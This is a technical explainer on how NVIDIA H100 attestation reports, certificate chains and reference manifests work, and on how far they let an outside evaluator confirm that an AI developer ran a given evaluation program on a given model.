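# What an NVIDIA H100 attestation report measures, and what it takes to prove which program ran

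## Remote attestation and the two processors involved

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which hardware it contains and which firmware or software it has loaded. The computer measures its own contents, and one of its chips signs the measurements with a key held inside the chip. The person checking then verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the values they expected. Remote attestation is a standard part of confidential computing, in which a customer runs sensitive work on a rented machine and wants assurance that the machine's owner cannot read or alter the work while it runs.

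The NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use to train and run AI models, has a confidential-computing mode. In this mode, it blocks the host machine from its protected memory, encrypts its traffic with the CPU, and can sign a report about its own state. The report is good evidence about the GPU, but it is much less clear whether it is also evidence about the program that used the GPU, and the program is usually what an outsider cares about. For example, if an AI company announces that its model passed a safety test, an outsider would want proof that the company ran that test on that model, and showing that the GPU is authentic is only a small part of that proof.

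### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same one, so two people who compute the same hash can conclude that they hold the same file. The reverse doesn't work: someone who sees only a hash learns nothing about the file behind it unless they can get a copy, or guess one, and compare. Most of the measurements in an attestation report are hashes of this kind, each covering one piece of firmware, software or configuration. (A few are short raw values.)

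A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps one key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the other key, which is public, can confirm that the owner signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain company or device. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on, until the chain reaches a root certificate that the checker already trusts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that chip makers use such chains to vouch for the keys inside their processors, so that a checker can confirm that a genuine chip signed a given report. The root belongs to NVIDIA for an H100 report and to the CPU's maker for a CPU report.

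A nonce is a random number that the person requesting a report picks afresh each time. The device must sign this number along with the report, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed values may date from when the machine booted, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues caution in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation.

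### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues also supply the standard names for the roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a decryption key or by accepting somebody's claim. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a relying party with enough expertise can run its own verifier.

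Besides the evidence, the verifier needs an endorsement, typically the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key, and reference values, which are the measurements that a device in good order should produce. NVIDIA provides both for the H100. It also operates a remote verification service, which NVIDIA's white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), describes as the primary way to validate the GPU's reports. A relying party who uses this service therefore depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the reference values and the verdict. The white paper also promises a local alternative for sites with no network connection, but its information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

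Even when the verdict is flawless, the relying party has to decide whether to trust the device. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. The verifier helps establish trustworthiness, but the relying party must still work out whether the evidence covers what it wants to know.

### Why the H100 needs a confidential VM

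A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, where it reads its files, loads its libraries and prepares its data. It then hands the heavy arithmetic to the GPU through a driver, which also runs on the CPU. On a typical cloud server, all of this happens inside a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical one with others. The hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, ordinarily has full access to both system memory and GPU memory, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) noted in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk. Protecting only the GPU's memory would achieve little, because the hypervisor could copy or replace the data before it left the CPU side.

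A confidential VM closes that gap. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never holds, and it blocks access from outside. Intel's technology for this is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nertney lists an Arm equivalent as well. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, are blunt about the dependence: NVIDIA's GPU protection "cannot operate independently". The confidential VM holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU, so whoever compromises the VM has undermined the GPU's protection too. (Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of the design by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver and intercepting its exchanges with the chip, since most of the other components are proprietary.)

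The confidential VM brings a difficulty of its own, though. The CPU keeps outside devices away from the VM's private memory, and the GPU is an outside device, so it cannot fetch its own input. NVIDIA's answer is a staging buffer, which its documents call a "bounce buffer". This is a patch of memory that the VM leaves open to everybody, host included, and in which it puts only protected data. A transfer to the GPU goes like this:

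1. When the driver loads inside the confidential VM, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol for identifying devices and agreeing keys. The two sides end up with a shared secret, from which they derive separate session keys for different engines and directions of travel. The list that Gu and colleagues compiled for the H100 comes to 44 keys.
2. The program asks for some data to go to the GPU. The driver encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also attaches a tag exposing any later alteration, and writes the result into the staging buffer.
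3. A copy engine on the GPU reads the buffer across PCIe, the physical link between the two processors. It checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of GPU memory.
4. The GPU's compute units work on the decrypted data at full speed. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, and the compute units cannot write outside it.

To return results, the GPU encrypts them into the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts them into the VM's private memory. Commands and CUDA kernels, the small compiled programs that run on the GPU, are also protected as they cross the link. The driver and the GPU each count messages, so decryption fails if the host resends an old message.

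Encryption slows the link. Nertney put its speed at about 4 gigabytes per second in 2023, at which rate filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds. Data in the GPU's own memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA reasons that common probing equipment can't reach this memory because it is inside the same package as the processor.

Gu and colleagues tested the path from the position of a hostile host and found some leaks. On the channel that carries the driver's instructions to the GPU's control processor, for example, the contents are encrypted but most of the bookkeeping data around them is not. A host could see which stage a call had reached, and could perhaps reorder, repeat or drop calls. The leaks they found exposed control information and timing, not model weights or prompts. They could not determine how secure the path used by ordinary CUDA programs is, because NVIDIA keeps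 that software closed-source.

### The running example

Suppose a developer promises to run an evaluation program E on its AI model, whose weights W are the file of numbers that training produced. E is a container image, a package that holds the program and the libraries and files it needs. The developer starts one confidential VM with one H100 attached, runs E there, and sends the score to an outside evaluator. The evaluator cannot enter the data centre, and wants proof that the developer ran E on W and did not use an edited copy of E or substitute a better-behaved model.

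Microsoft has rented out machines of this kind since September 2024, when *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) announced Azure confidential VMs that pair AMD processors with H100s. The configuration Microsoft benchmarked had 40 virtual CPU cores, 320 gigabytes of memory and one GPU.

In the standard vocabulary, the confidential VM and the GPU are the attesters, and the outside evaluator is the relying party. The verifier could be a service run by NVIDIA or Intel, or the evaluator's own software. The evaluator and the developer must first agree on exactly which files "E" and "W" refer to, most simply by exchanging hashes, so that there is something to compare the measurements with.

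E starts on the CPU, inside the confidential VM, and opens the file W. The driver encrypts the weights into the staging buffer, and the GPU decrypts them. The test questions take the same route in numerical form, and the GPU returns the model's answers. E can then grade the answers and record a score on the CPU without using the GPU again. Much of what distinguishes E from other evaluations, including its grading rule, may therefore never reach the H100.

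The example also differs from the usual use of confidential computing, whose goals Nertney gives as stopping the host from reading or altering the code and data in a customer's VM. Here the customer is the developer, and the evaluator distrusts the developer because the developer chose what went into the VM. Encryption doesn't stop the developer from loading the wrong program, so if anything helps the evaluator, it will be the measurements.

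### Three views of what the evidence proves

Accounts of what attestation establishes differ mainly in how much of the surrounding system they cover. Two of the positions below are NVIDIA's, because its 2023 description of the GPU and its later work with Intel and Microsoft address different questions.

NVIDIA's 2023 account describes how a customer can verify the GPU itself. Each H100 carries a unique secret key that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory, and it runs only firmware that NVIDIA signed. The GPU measures its firmware and security settings as it boots, and signs the results on request. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the report also records whether confidential-computing mode is on, off or in a developer setting, so that a customer can tell whether the hypervisor set the GPU up properly. Once a verifier has matched the report against NVIDIA's reference values, the customer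 knows that the GPU is genuine and in a known state, and existing CUDA programs can run on it unchanged. Nertney describes this as extending the trust already placed in the CPU's confidential VM to the GPU, and advises customers to attest the VM as well.

Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA have since taken the position that neither the CPU nor the GPU should be trusted unless both are verified. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority verification service (2026) says that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment, a protected area of this kind). Intel recommends composite attestation, in which one request covers both processors. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from all three companies, adopts an "all-or-nothing" rule, under which a relying party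 should release its secrets only after a verifier has established that the CPU, the VM and every attached GPU are trustworthy and bound to one another. In the process described on NVIDIA's *Attestation* page for confidential containers, software in the VM likewise gathers evidence from both processors before a verifier releases any secret. This position is attractive to the outside evaluator because the CPU's report includes a launch measurement, a hash of the VM's initial contents, and E runs inside that VM.

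Some security researchers argue that even joint evidence doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe that attestation of a confidential VM certifies what code is running but not where. Physical access matters because Intel and AMD explicitly exclude active hardware tampering from what TDX and SEV-SNP defend against, and researchers have extracted signing keys by inserting a device on the memory bus, with equipment costing under $1,000. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signed statement, rooted in the cloud provider, that ties the VM to a machine in that provider's data centre. They reason that a provider has far more to lose in reputation than it could gain by tampering. Their design concerns CPUs, and they built it on Intel TDX. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the same concern to audits,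 arguing that a neutral third party should supply the machine so that no party with an incentive to cheat has physical access to it.

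## How the GPU proves its identity: certificates and the attestation key

NVIDIA said in 2023 that a customer can confirm that an H100 is genuine and in a known state. Keys inside the chip provide very good evidence that it is genuine.

An attacker could write software that imitates a GPU and answers the driver's requests with invented measurements, or load altered firmware onto a real H100 so that it reports whatever they like. The person who runs the host machine is well placed to try either. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, this person can rewrite the GPU's flash memory, unplug the card, and move it from one virtual machine to another. NVIDIA guards against altered firmware with secure boot and against imitations with a secret key in every chip, and the key that signs the GPU's reports depends on both.

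### Secure boot

Under secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the signature on the next piece before letting it run. The checks must begin with code that nobody can alter, so chip makers put the first instructions in a boot ROM, a read-only memory inside the chip. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, but NVIDIA says the on-die root of trust and the measurement of firmware during boot began with Hopper, the H100's generation.

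A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* gives the order in which the parts start. Much of the detail comes from Gu and colleagues, who attribute the reply to an NVIDIA engineer.

1. **External root of trust.** Some boards carry a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736. It starts first, controls all updates to the board's flash memory, and authenticates the FSP's firmware. It can also report on itself and on the flash contents. NVIDIA gives its external controllers a certificate chain of their own, which also ends in an NVIDIA root.
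2. **FSP (Foundation Security Processor).** This is a small processor inside the GPU. It starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host's CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware too, so on a board with an external controller this firmware has to pass two separate checks.
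3. **GSP (GPU System Processor).** The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware comes with the driver package, in two parts: a small first stage (GSP-FMC) and the main program (GSP-RM). The driver places both in ordinary, unprotected memory. It then sends the FSP the address of the first stage, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the first stage into the GPU, checks the signature and runs it. The first stage then copies, checks and starts the main program.
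4. **SEC2.** This security processor checks and decrypts data and commands that arrive from the confidential VM, and it wipes GPU memory after use. The forum reply puts it last, after the GSP. The handover takes place inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

The firmware sits in memory that the host can write to, but the FSP copies the first stage before checking its signature. The check fails if the host edits the original before the copy, and later edits have no effect.

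The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware, so an attacker could send their own key and a matching signature. The FSP must therefore have an independent way to recognise NVIDIA's key. Chip makers usually store a hash of the correct key in the chip, but the Linux documentation doesn't explain how the H100 checks the key.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once the firmware is in place, hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset. An attacker is therefore limited to firmware that NVIDIA signed, which could still include an old release with a known flaw. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list fuses for revoking old microcode among the H100's security settings, but an outsider can't tell from a successful boot which release the GPU is running. To prove which release it is running, the GPU has to measure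 its firmware and sign the result with a key that the outsider can recognise.

### The device identity key and its five certificates

The secret key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 is called the device identity key. It sits in fuses that nobody can rewrite and that only the GPU's own security hardware can read. A program that imitates an H100 has no such key. It could make one up, but it couldn't get NVIDIA to certify it. (This assumes that the factory kept no copy of the real keys, which a customer has to take on trust.)

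The evaluator doesn't know in advance which public key belongs to which GPU, and certificates supply that link. Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates on their way to the verifier and found a chain of five:

| Certificate | Whose key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | The root authority itself | Driver (the verifier then swaps in its own copy) |
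| Model | NVIDIA's authority for a GPU model | Root authority | Driver |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's provisioning authority | Model authority | Driver |
| Device identity | This GPU's device identity key | Provisioning authority | GPU |
| Attestation | This GPU's attestation key | This GPU, using its device identity key | GPU |

Intermediate authorities do the routine signing so that NVIDIA can keep its root key locked away instead of using it on the production line. Gu and colleagues don't describe what the model authority does, so the description in the table is a guess from its name. The provisioning authority presumably certifies each GPU directly. NVIDIA describes authorities that do this for the security chips in its network switch trays, with several for each manufacturing facility.

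Sources differ on where the device identity certificate comes from. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier retrieves it from the GPU, but according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides, the driver builds it from a public key in the GPU board's EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip. One of their diagrams, however, shows the finished certificate in that chip. The difference has little bearing on security because the certificate isn't secret and any alteration would break the provisioner's signature.

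### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and a measurement of its early firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP's boot ROM runs first, the GPU loads and authenticates the GSP's first-stage firmware, and the GPU then mixes the secret with "specific firmware measurements" to produce the key pair. They don't give the exact functions, but schemes of this kind have the general form

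$$m = H(\text{early firmware}), \qquad (k_{\text{secret}}, k_{\text{public}}) = \text{KeyGen}(\text{KDF}(s, m))$$

Here *s* is the fused secret, *H* is a hash function, and KDF is a key-derivation function, which means nobody can work out its inputs from its output. The same chip with the same firmware always derives the same key pair. If one bit of the early firmware changes, *m* changes, and the chip derives an unrelated pair. An attacker who knows *m* would still need *s* to derive the keys.

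The attestation key changes with the firmware, so a factory certificate can't cover it. Instead, the GPU creates an attestation certificate containing the new public key and signs it with its device identity key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement for the ConnectX-8 network adapter, which keeps its factory certificate in write-protected memory, generates two more certificates each time it boots, and signs its measurements with the private key for the last one.

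Secure boot rejects firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign, and the derived key lets a GPU recover if signed firmware has a bug that exposes the key. Suppose an attacker uses a bug in release A of the early firmware to steal the attestation key from one GPU. NVIDIA fixes the bug in release B. When the GPU boots release B, it derives a new attestation key, which the attacker doesn't have. If the GPU had used one key for all its reports, the theft would have compromised that GPU permanently.

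The thief still has the old key and the old certificate, though, and the GPU's signature on that certificate remains valid. A verifier therefore needs to determine which firmware a certificate belongs to.

### The firmware identifier

The attestation certificate contains a firmware identifier, or FWID. NVIDIA's verifier documentation for the H100 uses the term without defining it, but the company is more precise about the BlueField-3, one of its networking products. One of that device's identifiers is a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change after manufacture. Another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

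The H100's signed report also contains an FWID, and the verifier checks that the two match. If they differ, NVIDIA's remote service returns the error FWID_NOT_MATCHING (NVIDIA, *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*). The verifier used to include this check in a single pass or fail result for the whole certificate chain. In April 2025, NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) announced a more detailed results format that lists the match separately.

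The check catches a report that describes one release of the early firmware while the certificate belongs to another. It would not catch the thief in the example above, who could forge a report containing release A's identifier and attach release A's certificate, so that the two match. The thief could also copy all the other measurements from a healthy GPU, since the stolen key can be used to sign any report.

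To reject this forgery, the verifier has to check whether release A is still acceptable. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every result the verifier can return. The list includes whether the identifiers match, but not whether the identifier belongs to an approved release. NVIDIA may cover this case in some other way, but an evaluator who didn't want to rely on that could keep a list of acceptable identifiers and check the certificate's identifier against it.

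### Checking the chain

The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied runs inside the confidential VM. It first collects the five certificates, and NVIDIA's tool reports an error if it finds any other number. The verifier then replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy.

The whole chain depends on that substitution. Suppose the developer in the running example has modified the driver. The modified driver could invent a root authority, use it to certify an invented model authority, and so on down to an invented GPU and attestation key. Every signature in this chain would be correct, and the developer could sign any report they wanted. The verifier detects the fraud only because it compares the top of the chain with a root certificate it obtained separately. The other certificates don't need to be obtained separately, because each must carry a signature that leads back to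 the real root.

The verifier uses its own root certificate and checks the signatures one by one, starting at the device identity certificate and working up. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. If these checks pass, it requests the report from the GPU and uses the public key in the attestation certificate to check the report's signature.

NVIDIA distributes the trusted root certificate as a file in its attestation software. A customer who wants to check a rented GPU can install that software in their own VM and rely on the result. The outside evaluator can't, because the VM belongs to the developer, who could replace the root file or edit the verifier so that it always prints "success". The evaluator should therefore pick the nonce and ask for the raw certificates and the signed report. The developer's VM can safely relay these, but the evaluator should check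 them elsewhere, either with their own software or through NVIDIA's remote service.

### Revoked certificates and certificates on hold

A signature still verifies after its signing key has leaked. If someone extracted the device identity key from a single H100, they could certify any number of false attestation keys, give each one any FWID, and imitate the GPU on any computer. Updating the firmware wouldn't help, because the identity key never changes. NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate, assuming it found out about the leak.

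Verifiers look up revocations through OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The verifier sends NVIDIA's server a certificate's identifier, and the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the worked example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the answer is valid for one day. Someone who controlled the network could save a "good" answer and replay it during that day, even if NVIDIA had since revoked the certificate. A nonce in the request prevents this, but the protocol makes the nonce optional, and the sample command in NVIDIA's documentation switches it off. NVIDIA's own verifier, however, records whether the nonce came back correctly for every certificate in the chain and whether the server's signature was valid.

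OCSP probably can't protect against use of the stolen attestation key from release A. Gu and colleagues describe a check that starts at the device identity certificate and moves up the chain, which would leave out the attestation certificate that the GPU issues to itself. NVIDIA could revoke the device identity certificate instead, but that would disqualify the GPU even with repaired firmware.

The general standard for certificates lets an issuer revoke one temporarily by placing it on hold, and the issuer may later reinstate it. NVIDIA's verifier adds a warning to its results when it finds a certificate on hold, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also uses the status for reference manifests, the files of expected measurements. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, the troubleshooting guide advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement, but it gives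 no comparable advice about holds. An evaluator would do well to agree with the developer beforehand whether a hold counts as a failure, because a developer who has already announced a good score will have an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

The evaluator therefore depends on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its revocation and verification services would require a key tied to an NVIDIA account. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that lets sites with no outside connection store revocation data locally. These sites need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost.

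### Which processor signs the report

The sources disagree about which part of the GPU does the signing. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA and Microsoft's 2023 talk described the FSP as setting up confidential-computing mode and performing attestation, and the slides show the identity-key fuses next to it. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both jobs, and only SEC2 can read the device identity key. According to the forum reply, a dedicated attestation partition in the GSP signs the message.

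Gu and colleagues mostly follow the patents, and their 2026 conference slides list device attestation under SEC2. But when they describe the certificates, they tie the device identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, which fits the forum reply better.

The patents may partly describe an older design. NVIDIA filed them in 2021 and 2023, and the talk's diagram of the earlier A100 shows SEC2 where the H100 diagram shows the FSP. The Linux documentation describes a similar change, in which SEC2 started the GSP's secure boot on the A100's generation, but the FSP does so on Hopper without SEC2. The same document lists confidential-computing mode among the settings that software can query and change through the FSP. This makes the talk's account of the mode setting more likely, but it doesn't settle who signs the report.

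Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for anyone who already trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware, but an evaluator who wants to compare the FWID with a list needs to know which firmware it covers. If it covers the GSP's first stage, as Gu and colleagues' description suggests, a new driver package could change both the identifier and the attestation key. If it covers the FSP's firmware, an update to the board's flash memory would do so instead.

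NVIDIA is unlikely to settle the matter soon. A developer who asked about SEC2 in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2* was told that NVIDIA does not document it further. Census Labs, which assessed H100s with Intel TDX on early-access Google Cloud machines, found that the main attestation steps worked as expected but objected to firmware trust anchors that outsiders cannot verify independently. A customer can check that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but few people outside the company can examine whether it does what NVIDIA intends.

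### What a valid chain tells the evaluator

If the developer sends the evaluator a certificate chain and a signed report, and all the checks pass, then barring a stolen key, the evaluator knows that a real H100 signed the report and, from the FWID, which early firmware that GPU had loaded. Even a developer who controlled the host, the driver and the network could not fake this evidence.

The evaluator can also recognise the same GPU if it turns up again, because its identity certificate is unique. But the certificates don't identify the GPU's owner or location. A developer with a thousand H100s could answer the evaluator's request with any of them, including one that sits idle while the model runs in another building. The certificates would also be the same whether the GPU went on to process E's test questions with the weights W, ran a different model, or did nothing. They cover only the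 earliest firmware code, so the evaluator has to use the measurements in the report to check the rest of the GPU's state.

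## What the signed report contains and how a verifier checks it

The H100 uses its attestation key to sign a list of 64 measurements, and NVIDIA publishes the values each firmware release should produce. If the signed list matches the published values, the evaluator has good evidence for the second half of NVIDIA's 2023 claim, that the GPU is in a known state. However, NVIDIA hasn't published what the individual measurements refer to, so it knows more about that state than anyone else does.

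### The request and the response

The report follows version 1.1 of SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF. The GPU answers a GET_MEASUREMENTS request with a MEASUREMENTS response, which NVIDIA uses as the attestation report. In Google Cloud's API, the raw report consists of both the request and the response. An outside evaluator needs both because the request contains the evaluator's nonce.

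| Message | Field | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Header | 4 | Protocol version, request code (0xE0), whether to sign, which records to return |
| Request | Nonce | 32 | The evaluator's random number |
| Request | Slot | 1 | Which of the device's certificate chains to use |
| Response | Header | 4 | Protocol version, response code (0x60), two short parameters |
| Response | Count and length | 4 | Number of records and their total length |
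| Response | Records | About 3,500 | The 64 measurements |
| Response | Nonce | 32 | A random number from the GPU |
| Response | Opaque data | 2, plus up to 1,024 | Its length, then data in the manufacturer's own format |
| Response | Signature | 96 | Made with the attestation key |

Intel's published SPDM definitions give the nonce size, the response code and the limit on opaque data. The request code comes from an NVIDIA document (2025) about its network devices. Those devices use the SHA-384 hash function and sign with keys on the P-384 elliptic curve. The H100 seems to use the same algorithms. Its hashes are 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash, and the sample attestation key in Kostal and colleagues' draft standard is a P-384 key. A P-384 signature is two 48-byte numbers, which gives the 96 bytes in the table.

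Each record starts with 4 bytes that hold an index, a code for the measurement format and a size. The next 3 bytes hold the value's type and length, and the value follows. A record with a 48-byte hash is therefore 55 bytes long, and 64 such records take up 3,520 bytes.

SPDM lets manufacturers choose what goes in the opaque data. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA uses it to identify the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware image in the board's flash memory. The verifier needs both versions to look up the right expected values.

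The GPU signs the two messages together:

$$t = \text{request} \,\|\, \text{response without signature}, \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{secret}},\ \text{SHA-384}(t)\big)$$

The symbol ∥ means that one message directly follows the other, and the key is the attestation key from the previous section. If the developer alters the nonce, a measurement or a version number on the way to the evaluator, the hash of *t* changes and the signature no longer verifies.

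### What the 64 records cover

The best public description of the records is a short reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto it. The fuses hold permanent chip settings, and the driver-loaded firmware includes the GSP's. The reply does not mention the kernel driver itself.

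That doesn't show which component each record belongs to. NVIDIA's files of expected values label the records "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on. A developer asked on the same forum for a document that matches the numbers to components, and got no public answer. In 2026 the GitHub user lripoll96 asked NVIDIA again, in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, after one record didn't match its expected value.

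NVIDIA is more open about its network hardware. According to its documentation for those devices, records 15 and 16 hold the firmware identifiers that also appear in the device's certificates, and record 17 holds nine raw bytes identifying the vendor and model. The type field is little help on its own, because records 15 and 17 carry the same type code even though record 15 holds a firmware hash and record 17 a model number.

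The draft by Kostal and colleagues gives a partial hint about the GPU. It includes a sample result with named categories for the GB100, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The names include "HW config", "Fuses" and "Firmware microcodes", which fit the forum reply well. But the sample is only an illustration, and it mixes the two generations, since its model field decodes to "GH100", the name of the H100's chip.

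The two generations may also differ in which processor holds the GPU's identity. In lripoll96's output, the H100's model is listed as "GH100 A01 GSP BROM", which refers to the GSP's boot ROM, while the Blackwell category is "GB100 A01 FSP". This supports Gu and colleagues' link between the H100's identity certificate and the GSP, and is a reason not to assume that the Blackwell categories apply to the H100.

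Without knowing which component each number corresponds to, the evaluator can't write rules about particular components, such as accepting any VBIOS but only one version of the GSP firmware. It also can't easily calculate the expected values. The developer in the *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* thread asked for a way to reproduce them without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't offer one. In practice, the evaluator has to get the expected values from NVIDIA.

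### The two reference manifests

NVIDIA publishes the expected values in files called reference integrity manifests, or RIMs. A GPU needs two of them because the VBIOS and the driver package have separate release schedules. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives these examples of their names:

- NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, for driver version 535.104.05 on the H100's chip.
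- NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001, for VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01. The guide doesn't explain the other numbers, but they presumably identify the board and chip model.

The "driver" manifest covers the GPU firmware in the driver package, so its name is a little misleading.

Each manifest is an XML file with one entry per record. Each entry has an index, a size, one or more allowed hashes and a flag that marks it as active or inactive. In the guide's sample, the inactive entries contain only zeros, so a verifier has nothing to compare. The number of "alternatives" is the number of acceptable values at that index. NVIDIA might allow several if, for instance, healthy GPUs leave the factory with different fuse settings.

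NVIDIA signs each manifest, and the file includes certificates for the signing key. The verifier checks these certificates against its own copy of the root certificate, as it does with the GPU's certificates. The evaluator can accept a manifest from anyone, including the developer, because an edited file would fail the signature check.

NVIDIA can also retire a driver or VBIOS release by revoking a certificate in its manifest's chain. It tells users who see the revoked status that the version is no longer usable and that they must switch to another.

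### Comparing the report with the manifests

Gu and colleagues traced the comparison in NVIDIA's verifier, and NVIDIA's lists of errors and results fill in some details. Once the certificate chain has passed, the check goes as follows:

1. Check the signature on the report, and check that the nonce in the request is the one the evaluator chose.
2. Read the driver and VBIOS versions from the opaque data.
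3. Fetch the manifest for each version from NVIDIA's manifest service, or open a stored copy.
4. Check that each manifest has the correct format (its schema), a valid and unrevoked certificate chain, a good signature and the right version number.
5. Merge the active entries from both manifests into one list of expected values. If both manifests have an active entry at the same index, stop with an error.
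6. Compare each expected value with the record at the same index. The record passes if it equals any of the allowed alternatives.
7. Report every index that failed. One failure is enough to fail the GPU.

In symbols, let $r_i$ be the value of record $i$, and let $A_D$ and $A_V$ be the sets of active indexes in the driver and VBIOS manifests. If $D_i$ and $V_i$ are the values that each manifest allows at index $i$, the GPU passes when

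$$A_D \cap A_V = \varnothing, \qquad r_i \in D_i \ \text{ for all } i \in A_D, \qquad r_i \in V_i \ \text{ for all } i \in A_V$$

Here is a small example with three records, using made-up hashes of four characters.

| Index | Driver manifest allows | VBIOS manifest allows | GPU's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7c1e | (inactive) | 7c1e | Match |
| 1 | (inactive) | 30b8 or e452 | e452 | Match with the second alternative |
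| 2 | (inactive) | 91fd | 05a6 | Mismatch |

The GPU fails because of index 2. Its signature is still valid, so the evaluator knows that a real H100 produced the value 05a6, which NVIDIA doesn't list for that VBIOS version. The cause might be tampering, a changed fuse or a bug, and the evaluator can't tell which from the hash.

If the driver manifest also had an active entry at index 1, the verifier would stop before comparing anything. The error would probably be in the manifests, and NVIDIA suggests trying other versions of the driver or VBIOS and reporting the problem.

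The developer can't avoid the mismatch by naming a different VBIOS version, since the version is part of the signed message. Sending the wrong manifest wouldn't work either, because the verifier compares the manifest's version with the GPU's.

The rule places no limit on records without an active entry. Similarly, in the sample result from Kostal and colleagues, the verifier found no reference values for the fuses and some boot microcode, yet the GPU's overall status is "affirming", the draft's term for a pass. An evaluator could download the H100's manifests and count the active entries before deciding how much to rely on a match.

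### Reading the result

The verifier returns its findings as a list of claims, most of which are true or false. The current version of NVIDIA's list has 31 for each GPU. Many cover the certificates and signatures. The most important claims about the GPU's state are these:

| Claim | Good value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| measres | success | The measurements match the manifests |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match | true | The driver manifest is for the version on this GPU |
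| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-version-match | true | The VBIOS manifest is for the version on this GPU |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict | true | No index is active in both manifests |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |

A version match means that the verifier used the right manifest, but the version itself may be old. lripoll96's H100 passed attestation on 1 March 2026 with VBIOS version 96.00.CF.00.01 and a driver from NVIDIA's 580 series. But NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for that series give 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum VBIOS for an H100 in confidential-computing mode. The version numbers are hexadecimal, so D9 is later than CF. A GPU can apparently pass with firmware below NVIDIA's stated minimum as long as a valid manifest exists for that firmware. An evaluator who cares about known flaws should therefore set their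 own minimum versions.

NVIDIA defines the last two claims in the table in one line each and doesn't explain how it derives them, although they appear to be exactly what an evaluator wants. Both were null in a failed check that lripoll96 ran on 2 March. lripoll96 attributed this to a known issue that NVIDIA was tracking internally. The evaluator's software should at least not treat an empty value or a missing result as a good one. When NVIDIA's remote service runs into an error, it returns an error code and an empty claim.

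### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

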